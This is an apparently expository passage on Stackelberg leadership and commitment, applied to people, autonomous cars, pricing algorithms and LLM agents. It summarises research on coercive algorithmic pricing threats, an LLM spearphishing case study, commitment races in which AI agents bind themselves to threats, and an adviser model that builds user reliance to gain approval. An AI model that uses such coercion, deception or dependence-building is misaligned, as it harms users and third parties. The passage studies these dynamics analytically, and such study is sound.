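A follower who passes up money may have made a mistake, or may be best-responding given aims that include fairness, equality or punishing greed. In the security games, attackers choose between gambles with different rewards, penalties and chances of success, so mistakes are plausible. Some attackers may also accept a lower average payoff because they dislike risk. In the markets and the ultimatum game, people turned down money mainly when accepting it would have left them with less than the other player.

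Experiments can separate mistakes from concern for fairness by changing the leader's payoffs while keeping the follower's the same. A follower who cares about fairness should then behave differently, while one who makes mistakes should behave as before. Practice and simpler instructions should also reduce mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to reduce a dislike of inequality. For extortion, researchers could tell everyone that they face a fixed rule and vary only whether its earnings go to another person or to nobody. This would separate the two possible effects of knowing about the computer in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

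If followers make mistakes, a leader can influence their response but not guarantee it. With 41% coverage of A, the quantal attacker chooses A 82% of the time instead of always. The leader can make the response it wants more likely by increasing the follower's material incentive to choose it, although this may lower the leader's own payoff.

A stronger material incentive may fail if followers care about more than their own payoff. In Stackelberg's original duopoly, a follower that responds to the leader's 6 units by producing 4 units instead of 3 earns 8 instead of 9 and cuts the leader's profit from 18 to 12. The follower gives up 1 unit of profit to narrow the gap between their profits from 9 to 4. It prefers this if it would give up more than one-fifth of a unit of profit to narrow the gap by one unit.

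Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 theory of fairness describes such a follower as maximizing its own profit minus α times the leader's lead. If the leader produces x units and stays ahead, the follower's best response is

(12 − x)/2 + kx/2, where k = α/(1 + α).

The second term is the extra output the follower produces because they dislike being behind. The leader's profit is x × (12 − (1 + k)x)/2, which peaks at 18/(1 + k). Once α exceeds one-seventh, this is less than the 16 the leader would earn by producing 4 units, as in simultaneous play. So even a mild dislike of being behind can make leadership worthless in this market.

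This follower still best-responds, and a leader who knows the follower's aims can still predict and influence its choices. But the leader has to account for the follower's known willingness to refuse before moving, so that willingness works much like a commitment. Leaders in Huck and colleagues' larger game seem to have learned this from experience. As followers increasingly punished high output and rewarded low output, commitments to a cooperative output of 6 or 7 units rose from 9.9% of all commitments in the first half to 24.4% in the second.

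## AI systems that commit or move first with people

An AI system can act as a leader with people only if something restricts its later behaviour and those people know about the restriction before they choose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that commits to erasing any private information it receives. Even if the system does this reliably, people who can't check have little reason to trust it more than one that keeps everything.

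A policy that stays fixed after release is the most obvious candidate for a commitment. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to refund more than $50. If the chatbot follows the instruction, a customer who wants $80 has to take $50 or leave, much as Schelling's seller had to accept $16,000. But the shop can rewrite the instruction at any time, and a persistent customer may persuade the chatbot to ignore it. A customer who knows this has a reason to keep arguing. A $50 limit enforced by the payment system would bind the shop more firmly than the same limit in the chatbot's instructions.

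Speed lets a system act before anyone else, but it doesn't restrict what the system does next. A program that can place an order in a millisecond can often cancel it just as quickly. Moving fast creates a commitment only if the action is hard to reverse, like signing a contract or driving into the middle of a junction.

A system that treats everyone alike can also build a reputation quickly. Suppose the chatbot gives a discount to 20% of the customers who ask for one. A customer who asks once learns little from the answer, but 400 customers who pool their answers can estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. Together they face something like a mixed commitment. The shop then has a reason to stick to its policy, since customers who hear of an exception will want one too. This doesn't work if conversations stay private or the shop changes the policy faster than customers can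 learn it.

Publishing a program's code shows people what the program would do, but it binds the owner only if the owner can't replace the program later. People also need proof that the published code is the code actually running. Even then, nobody can work out everything a large language model will do by reading its billions of parameters. Records of past behaviour let people see broken promises, so the owner has more to lose by breaking one, but they don't bind the owner directly.

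| Feature | Does it restrict later behaviour? | Do people know before they choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed at release | Until the next update, unless users can talk the system out of it | Only if they have read about it or seen it in action |
| Speed | Only if the action is hard to reverse | Yes, if they see the action in time |
| Same behaviour with many people | Indirectly, through reputation | Yes, if they share their experiences |
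| Inspectable code | Only if the owner can't replace it | Yes, if they can verify and understand it |
| Public records | Indirectly, by exposing breaches | They know past behaviour only |

### Cars that plan on the driver's response

Software for autonomous cars has traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles, predicting where they will go and staying out of their way. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out that such a car may never merge on a highway and can get stuck at a four-way stop. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead let the car account for how its own movements would change what a human driver did.

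The researchers first estimated what drivers want using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The estimate is a weighted sum of features such as the distances to the edge of the lane and to other cars. For each plan it considers, the car computes the driver's best response, then picks the plan that gives the best result by its own objective after that response. This is backward induction, and Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as approximately solving a Stackelberg game.

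The car influenced drivers in several ways that nobody had programmed as signals. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

The model assumes that the driver responds to the car's plan, but a real driver sees only the car's movements so far, and the car can still abandon the rest of its plan. Nudging into a lane is therefore a weak commitment at first and becomes a strong one once the car has no room to go back.

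Assuming that other drivers will always best-respond is also dangerous if they make mistakes. In the earlier game of chicken, a leader that goes straight gets 1 if the other driver dodges, and a leader that dodges gets −1 if the other driver goes straight. If the payoff from a crash is −1,000 instead of −5, going straight is better only if the other driver fails to dodge in fewer than about one in 500 encounters. A car that assumes a perfect response would go straight however often drivers failed to dodge.

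A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), allows for some error by treating drivers as "(noisily) optimal". It also lets the car test drivers, for example by inching forward at an intersection to find out whether a driver is attentive or aggressive. Testing drivers worked significantly better than just watching them. Inching forward is a useful test partly because it doesn't commit the car, which can still stop if the driver doesn't.

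*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared three policies in a later experiment. Fifty licensed drivers in New York City met autonomous cars at intersections in a virtual-reality simulator, 12 times each. One car never yielded, another always intended to yield, and the third adapted to the driver using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Each car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time.

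Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, report who went first in each group of trials. Added up, their counts give these results:

| Car's policy | Car went first when it had right of way | When the person had right of way | When right of way was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 68 of 71 | 70 of 74 | 47 of 50 |
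| Adapts to the driver | 41 of 75 | 23 of 75 | 20 of 50 |
| Always yields | 21 of 75 | 14 of 75 | 13 of 49 |

The car that never yielded went first about 95% of the time, whether or not it had right of way. The adaptive car went first in 42% of all trials. By Dahl's measure, switching from the adaptive policy to the unyielding one gave the car a power of 0.53 over who went first. Some of this was because the unyielding car didn't slow down and so got there sooner. But once a car is already crossing, the other driver can only wait or crash, which is how commitment works in the game of chicken.

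Drivers couldn't know a car's policy in advance, because all the cars looked the same and appeared in random order. They could respond only to its movements, which explains why the car that always yielded did so badly. It approached at a slow, constant speed, and its firm policy of giving way was of little use to drivers who couldn't tell whether it would stop. Drivers reported more hesitation with it than with either of the others, and in about a quarter of trials it ended up going first. One driver recalled, "I just waited there until they eventually went."

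Drivers found the unyielding car the most stressful and the adaptive one the least. Of the 34 who commented on the unyielding car, 20 called it aggressive, though one said that its firmness "makes it easy for me to know I should yield". The unyielding car therefore got drivers to yield but also stressed them, even when they understood what it was doing.

Broaddus and colleagues used the same data to model how drivers respond, without assuming they respond optimally. Their method predicts a driver's acceleration or braking from the positions of both cars over three seconds, allowing half a second for the driver to react. The predictions fitted most of the data well. But the researchers fitted separate models for trials in which the person went first and trials in which the car did, so the models can describe how hard a driver brakes but not whether the driver will give way, which is what a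 car would most need to predict in order to lead.

A car can also take the follower's losses into account. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for inconvenience, defined as how much worse off the other driver is than in the alternative that is best for them. In the original game of chicken, going straight gives the car 1 but leaves the other driver with −1 instead of 1, an inconvenience of 2. With a weight of w on inconvenience, going straight is worth 1 − 2w to the car, compared with −1 for dodging. The car gives way when w is above 1, which means it gives more weight to the other driver's loss than to an equal loss of its own. The same paper finds that a courtesy term helps explain how people drive.

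Whole fleets can influence traffic in a similar way. Sadigh describes systems that choose routes for autonomous cars on the assumption that human drivers will then take the quickest road. In simulations, the average delay in the best equilibrium with altruistic autonomous cars was a quarter of that in the worst equilibrium with selfish ones. This exaggerates the benefit of altruism, since some of the difference comes from comparing a best case with a worst case. The human drivers don't need to know the fleet's policy, because they respond to the traffic it creates.

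### Prices that follow a rule

Some online retailers use software that checks rivals' prices and adjusts their own, and some of these programs react much faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that this difference in speed can raise prices even if the firms don't collude.

Part of the effect comes from speed. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a slow firm expects its faster rival to undercut whatever price it sets, so it has less to gain from a low price. It therefore prices above the competitive level, and the faster firm charges slightly less. This matches the earlier example of price competition, with the slow firm as the leader. Both firms gained in that example, so the slow firm has no reason to match its rival's speed.

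The fast firm can gain more if its software follows a rule other than its best response. The firm then becomes the leader, even though it sets its price last. Suppose it promises to match whatever its rival charges. The slow firm then sells 12 minus its own price, so it earns the most by charging 6. Both firms charge 6 and earn 36 each, the most they could earn by colluding.

The fast firm can do better still with a threat. Suppose its rule is to charge 5.50 if the slow firm charges 7.50, and otherwise to give its product away. The slow firm then earns 18.75 by charging 7.50 and at most 18 at any other price.

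| What the fast firm does | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its price at the same time | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Best-responds to the slow firm's price | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Matches the slow firm's price | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Threatens to charge nothing | 7.50 | 5.50 | 18.75 | 46.75 |

Customers as a group are slightly worse off in the last case than if the firms had colluded. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study rules of this kind over many periods and reach similar conclusions. Compared with full collusion, the firm with the algorithm can earn more and customers can be worse off. The method works even if the rival cares only about its immediate profit, probably because the fast firm reacts before the rival can next change its price, so the rival suffers the consequences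 straight away. In the paper's simulations where the rival learned by experience, prices quickly reached the coercive level.

These rules are only partly binding. At a price of 6, a firm that has promised to match its rival could raise its profit from 36 to 40.50 by cutting its price to 4.50. Software reduces this temptation to the extent that it sets prices automatically and its owners seldom rewrite it. They can still rewrite it, so Brown and MacKay call the commitment imperfect. The rival usually can't read the code, but it can learn the rule by changing its own price and watching how the firm responds. It may also know how fast the software reacts. In a letter to the UK competition regulator, MacKay and Brown noted that one company advertised software that could react to rivals "in 90 seconds" for $249 a month, or hourly for $79.

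In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay found evidence of this behavior in hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers. The retailers changed their prices at regular intervals, but some did so much more often than others. The faster retailers reacted quickly to price changes by slower ones and had substantially lower prices.

These patterns fit the theory and are hard to explain if all firms set prices simultaneously. They don't directly show that the algorithms raised prices, because nobody observed the same market without the algorithms. Faster retailers might also charge less because they have lower costs. The estimate that everyone pays more depends on the model, in which even the faster firm's lower price is above the competitive level.

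### The first offer in a market of AI agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. Each customer's assistant had to find a business that offered certain items and amenities, such as a Mexican restaurant with live music, at the lowest price. The assistants could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay.

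The assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in a market for contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Being listed first in the search results made little difference with the leading models, so the assistants weren't just favouring whatever came first.

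These businesses gained because the assistants didn't wait to compare offers, whereas Stackelberg's leader gains because the follower responds optimally to its move. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $12, $11 and $10, in that order. An assistant that compares the offers pays $10, and the last restaurant gains by seeing the prices it has to beat. If the assistant takes the first offer instead, it pays $12, and restaurants learn to invest in speed rather than lower prices.

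Customers often did worse with more options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses made early offers more likely to be bad.

A customer could remove the advantage of speed by having the assistant commit to collecting offers until a deadline. The customer would then be the leader, and businesses that knew about the deadline would have to compete on price. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, and their agents didn't learn from earlier transactions. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

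Language models can also choose messages by predicting how the recipient will react. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) develops a theory of such interactions. The leader doesn't know exactly how the follower reasons, so it starts with a guess and revises it to fit the follower's behaviour. The case study is spearphishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message tailored to one person. A second language model plays the recipient, so the study illustrates the theory without testing it on people. The attacker succeeds by giving the recipient false beliefs, which Stackelberg's leader doesn't need to do.

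### Assistants that commit for their users

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the possibility of an arms race between AI assistants. It argues that some assistants will be better than others at committing to a course of action, and that these will tend to get more for their users, possibly at other people's expense. The most successful assistants, from their users' point of view, will therefore be the ones that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*".

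The main example is a disagreement between two people, Rita and Robert, about which restaurant to go to. Suppose Rita gets 2 and Robert gets 1 if they both go to her favourite, the payoffs are reversed if they both go to his, and both get 0 if they go to different places. If Rita's assistant makes a booking that she can't cancel and tells Robert, his best response is to join her, because he gets 1 there and 0 anywhere else.

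Whether Rita's commitment leaves Robert worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. He loses 1 if they would have gone to his favourite, and nothing if they would have gone to hers. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They often end up in different places and average only two-thirds each, so Rita's commitment makes both of them better off than they would be in that equilibrium.

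*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes Robert's situation as coercion, in the sense that his options are more limited. He can still go to either restaurant, but at one of them he would now eat alone. He may resent this and trust Rita less, without realizing that the assistant was responsible. The stakes are higher if Rita and Robert are politicians dividing public money between education and social care, especially if they leave the details to their assistants.

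An assistant's commitment works only if it also binds the user. Robert can bypass the assistant and ask Rita directly, and if she can overrule it, she is in the same position as a bargainer who has made no commitment. He may also refuse an arrangement he considers unfair, as many people do in the ultimatum game. If both assistants commit before either hears from the other, Rita and Robert eat alone, just as two drivers in a game of chicken crash if both commit to going straight.

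The ability to commit can also help everyone involved. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that assistants could make commitments that others can verify, and so reach agreements, on trade or carbon credits for example, that people would struggle to negotiate themselves. One way is a program equilibrium, in which each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other side's code.

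Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This cooperation is fragile, because a trivial difference in the code would lead to defection. Exchanging code may also be impractical for large models, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues let agents accept or reject proposed actions instead. In their simulations, agents trained with this method earned more than agents trained with several existing methods.

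*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accordingly calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Its effects depend on which commitments an assistant can make. The restaurant booking is unconditional and mainly benefits whoever commits first. The program in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates in return for cooperation, so both players gain equally. A market that let assistants make only conditional promises might keep many of the benefits of commitment without the race to commit first, although conditional promises can also be used for extortion.

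### Training methods with a leader and a follower

Some methods for training AI systems use the same mathematics but don't make the system a leader over anyone. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. One policy, the leader, writes an answer, and another, the follower, sees it and tries to write a better one. A preference model compares the two answers by predicting which one people would choose. The leader learns to write answers that are hard to improve on, and the follower learns to improve on the leader's answers.

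The method is useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so no answer beats both of the others. If the leader picks A, the follower answers with C, and 40% of people still prefer A. The leader therefore picks A, because only 35% would prefer B to the follower's best reply, and only 25% would prefer C.

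This leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees the actual answer and not just the probabilities. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the follower's answers beat those from two standard training methods. The follower could also improve answers from models it hadn't trained with.

People only supply the preferences. They don't observe a commitment and respond to it, so the method gives the AI no power over them in the sense discussed here. A model trained this way could still lead people once it is in use, as could a model trained any other way.

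### When people move first

People often lead and the AI system responds. Zhu describes a user who tries to get around a language model's safety training as leading, because the user chooses a prompt while anticipating the response, and the model responds as its training dictates. But the developer moved earlier, when it trained the model. If the developer chose that training with such users in mind, it is the leader and they are its followers. If it didn't anticipate them, they can exploit the model's fixed behaviour. A fixed policy therefore benefits its owner only if the owner has correctly predicted how people will respond.

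If people know that an autonomous car always gives way, their best response is to go first. *Behavioral Adaptation in Mixed Traffic* describes an experiment that varied the share of defensive autonomous cars on the road. As the share rose, aggressive drivers more often turned left without yielding. Aggressive and moderate drivers also took more advantage of the cars' caution when changing lanes, while defensive drivers didn't change their behaviour. More autonomous cars could therefore make some human driving more dangerous.

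In theory, a car could prevent this by going straight only occasionally. In the original game of chicken, a driver who expects the car to go straight with probability q gets −q on average by dodging and 1 − 6q by going straight, so dodging is better when q exceeds one-fifth. If the payoff from a crash is −1,000 instead of −5, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. But a manufacturer could hardly adopt such a policy, because a car that really went straight one time in a thousand would sometimes hit a driver who had misjudged it.

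## What the best-response model leaves out

Earlier sections relaxed the model by letting followers misread a commitment, break ties against the leader, make mistakes or care about fairness. But they mostly kept the assumptions that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, only one side can commit, the follower doesn't change during the interaction, and neither side chooses which game they are playing.

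### Learning what the follower wants

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try different commitments and watch the responses. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, suppose the leader knows only that the follower switches from R to L once p, the probability of U, is high enough. It can commit to p = 0.5, then try 0.75 if the follower played R or 0.25 if it played L, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten trials locate the switching point to within a thousandth. The leader doesn't learn the follower's exact payoffs, but it needs only the switching point to choose its best commitment.

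When the leader has more actions, it has to map regions of commitments, each of which produces a different response. The number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

Learning is harder still if the leader meets a different kind of follower each time. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that knows neither what types of follower exist nor how common they are. It measures the leader's regret, which is the total loss compared with always using the best commitment.

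If the leader sees only the followers' actions, and the followers' payoffs are 32-bit numbers, its regret can be on the order of 2⁶⁴, even though no round is worth more than 1. The proof uses a large collection of games, each with a different small region of commitments that gives the leader a positive payoff. Outside that region, the leader sees the same responses in every game, so it has to try the regions one by one. These games may be much harder than typical ones, but they show that no method works well in every game.

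The leader can do much better if it also finds out each follower's type after the round. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. The algorithm estimates how common each type is, sets aside the rare ones and maps the responses of the rest. It then discards clearly inferior commitments and repeats the process with half the margin of error. To learn an attacker's type, a security force would have to identify the attacker afterwards, and often it can't.

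### Followers that feign other preferences

Methods in which the leader learns from followers' responses assume that followers respond honestly. A follower that knows the leader is learning may instead respond as if it had different payoffs, so that the leader chooses a commitment that suits the follower.

In Conitzer's game, an honest follower gets 0.5 from the leader's best commitment. Suppose that while the leader is experimenting, the follower plays R only if the leader plays D at least 99% of the time. The leader then commits to playing D 99% of the time, which is optimal given the responses it observed, and gets 2.01 instead of 2.5. The follower plays R and gets 0.99, almost twice as much as an honest follower.

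*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower that knows the leader's payoffs can always compute the best preferences to feign, or come as close to them as it likes, in polynomial time. The follower in effect becomes the leader, because it picks the outcome it wants and threatens to answer every other commitment in the way that is worst for the leader. The leader accepts any outcome that gives it at least its guaranteed payoff, which is 1 in Conitzer's game, so that payoff is the only limit on what the follower can achieve.

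A follower that feigns preferences gets a lower payoff while the leader is still learning. If the leader tries p = 0.25, the follower has to play L to keep up the pretense and gets 0.25, when R would have given it 0.75. A follower that will deal with the leader for a long time can recover this loss later, but a customer who visits a shop once can't. A leader that learns from many one-time followers therefore has less to fear from feigned preferences.

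*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a leader can protect itself. In the paper's example, a defender can patrol one of two wildlife areas, and a poacher attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and loses 1 if caught. Otherwise, type A gains 3 in area 1 and one-third in area 2, while type B gains 1 in either. The defender gets 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher escapes.

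| Poacher's behaviour | Chance of a patrol in area 1 | Area attacked | Poacher's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, honest | 75% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type B, honest | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type A, imitating B | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Type A gains by imitating type B, because the defender then patrols area 1 less often. The defender can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time when the poacher appears to be type B. A real type B then prefers area 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by only about 0.005. To pass for type B, a type A poacher would also have to attack area 2 and would lose one-third on average, so it does better to behave honestly. The defender's average payoff over the two types rises from 0 to about 0.25.

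This defence requires a larger commitment, since the defender has to commit in advance to how it will use whatever it learns. Gan and colleagues also prove that finding the best plan of this kind, even approximately, is computationally hard in general. It becomes manageable if the defender can randomize over plans and chooses only among those that make honesty optimal for every type.

Feigned preferences can benefit the leader too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader limited to unconditional commitments defects, and each player gets 1. Suppose the follower consistently acts as if it prefers to return cooperation, but only when the leader cooperates with at least 99% probability. The leader then commits to cooperating 99% of the time, and both players get about 3. The follower would earn more by defecting, but it has to keep cooperating or the leader would realize it was pretending.

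### When both sides can commit

If both sides can commit, each may try to do so first. Suppose each firm in Stackelberg's duopoly can either commit immediately to producing 6 units or wait. If only one firm waits, it sees its rival's commitment and best-responds. If both wait, they choose simultaneously.

| | Commit to 6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 6** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Wait** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

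Like the game of chicken, this game has two equilibria in which one firm leads and the other follows. In a third, each firm commits with probability 2/11 and earns 14.7 on average, less than the 16 each would earn if neither could commit. The ability to commit can therefore harm both firms if they both have it, even though it benefits a firm that has it alone.

van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, ask which firm will lead if one has lower costs. Suppose production still costs firm 2 nothing but costs firm 1 a dollar per unit. Compared with simultaneous choice, leading is worth 2.35 to firm 2 and 1.39 to firm 1. If both commit to the outputs they would choose as leaders, firm 2 still earns 3.25, while firm 1 loses 2.50. Committing is less risky for firm 2, and van Damme and Hurkens prove that it will lead, using the same comparison of risks as in their work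 on prices. That comparison can't choose between identical firms, which rarely ended up as leader and follower in the experiments described earlier.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that a contest like this could lead advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies", because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and "cowards", because they give in to credible ones. Once such an agent learns that another has committed, it best-responds and becomes the follower, so it has a reason to bind itself before it learns about the other agent. Which agent is first in this sense depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. Even thinking about the other agent can be a disadvantage, because accurately predicting its commitment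 has the same effect as seeing it.

An agent that commits early knows less and so risks making worse commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have different standards of fairness. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second system can use at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first gets $66.67 and the second gets $33.33. If the first has committed to insisting on $66.67 and the second on $50, they can't agree, although both were trying to be fair.

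One objection is that people can make threats too, yet serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit more firmly than a person by altering its own code, could make its commitments more credible, and might be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. These are reasons for concern, not evidence that such races will happen, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

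A follower can also make early commitments unprofitable by sometimes refusing unfair demands. In the example, the second system could accept the demand for $66.67 with a probability of 74%. The first system would then get $49.33 on average, less than the $50 it would get from an equal split. If the first system has already bound itself, the two still reach an agreement 74% of the time instead of never. But the second system has to be bound to its refusals, because once it faces the demand, it would do better to accept. The rule also doesn't settle whose standard of fairness is right.

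*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an advanced AI could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Four days after posting it, its author reported "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

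Commitments can also help both sides cooperate if each side's commitment can depend on the other's. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) study players who commit to rules for reacting to one another's actions. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, can enforce such a rule. They prove that these games have equilibria and that in some of them every player does better than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

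For example, suppose two neighbours can pay into a shared project, and each dollar paid gives each of them 75 cents of benefit. Neither would pay alone. If each commits to matching the other's payment up to $10, they can each pay $10 and gain a net $5. Neither risks paying for a neighbour who contributes nothing.

### Games that commitments leave unchanged

In some games, the power to commit makes no difference. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what other players commit to. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves the players' equilibrium payoffs unchanged.

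In one example of a game that isn't resilient, one player decides whether to hand over a coin, and the other can then trigger a nuclear war. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because it would be irrational for the second to start a war over it. If the second player can commit to starting a war unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over. A game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, because nobody can gain by making a threat.

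Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller has delivered. In the first, both sides put down a deposit, and a program can check whether a digital item is the one the seller promised. A buyer who disputes a correct delivery loses the deposit. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. The buyer gains $40 from an honest trade.

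Now suppose the seller commits to sending the item only if the buyer is bound to dispute it. The buyer agrees, because trading and losing the deposit still leaves the buyer $20 better off, while not trading gains nothing. The seller receives the same amount either way, so would do this only if willing to harm the buyer for no profit. The attack also requires that the buyer can make a binding commitment, since otherwise the seller has nothing to demand.

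The second system is resilient because it sends contested disputes to an outside judge who occasionally makes mistakes. A false dispute might therefore cost the seller money, so the seller no longer has a reason to force one.

Rules can therefore protect people from some commitments without stopping anyone from making them. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. Checking whether a game is resilient is computationally hard in general, but there is an efficient method for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move.

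### A person whose reliance grows

The followers discussed so far may learn or pretend, but the leader doesn't change how strongly they respond to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser grows because of what the adviser says. The adviser can't act on the world itself, and the person is free to ignore it.

In Oberman's example, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The person still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

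The model has two equations. Let xₜ be the person's situation in round t, mₜ the adviser's message, and εₜ the probability that the person follows it. The next situation is then drawn from

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ),

where T₀ gives the probabilities if the person acts as they would have without the adviser, and D gives them if the person does what the message recommends. The second equation describes how reliance changes:

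εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(mₜ) is how strongly a message builds it. Flattering messages, for example, might have a high η. The last factor means reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 1. If δ is 0.05 and every message has an η of 0.1, reliance approaches two-thirds.

Oberman defines power differently for the person and the adviser. The person's power is their guaranteed payoff against anything the adviser might say, with reliance held at its current level. When the person isn't following the advice, they must act without using anything the adviser tells them. The adviser's power is how far it can move the person's actions and the results from what would have happened without the adviser. In a single round, the adviser can change the probability of any event by at most ε.

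In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always choose the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one, they choose it with probability ε. By Dahl's measure, the adviser's power over the choice is therefore ε, and the person's guaranteed payoff is 1 − ε. More generally, Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases the person's guaranteed payoff if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do.

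### When building reliance pays

Oberman assumes that the adviser maximizes the person's approval of its messages. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance, which costs it c in immediate approval. Each unit of reliance adds α to its approval in every later round, because people who rely on an adviser question it less. The adviser values approval in the next round at γ times approval now, so a higher γ means a more patient adviser. It never builds reliance if γ is at or below

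γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

The formula is easiest to understand when reliance never fades (δ = 0). Starting from no reliance, one message then raises approval by αη in each later round, which is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. This exceeds c only if γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.909. An adviser with a γ of 0.95 is patient enough, but if reliance returns to zero at the end of each session, the adviser also needs enough rounds left for the later approval to exceed c. Building reliance in the first round brings 0.097 in later approval in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

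The extra round has little immediate effect on the person. In a 16-round session, the best policy contains only one message that builds reliance, because sending another in the second round would lose the adviser more than it gained, so reliance rises to just 1%. Without resets, the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%, and the person's guaranteed payoff would fall from 1 to about 0.53 per round. An adviser with a γ of 0.99 would stop at about 90%. The length of the relationship can therefore matter as much as the adviser's objective.

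A safety check at launch can't prevent this, because reliance may be zero then and grow later. Short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, and a cap on reliance limits how much control the person loses. In the example, a 5% cap would guarantee them at least 0.95 per round.

Neither safeguard can reverse harm that has already happened. Suppose the adviser keeps recommending an irreversible mistake, and the person follows the advice 5% of the time. After 50 rounds, there is a 92% chance that they have made the mistake.

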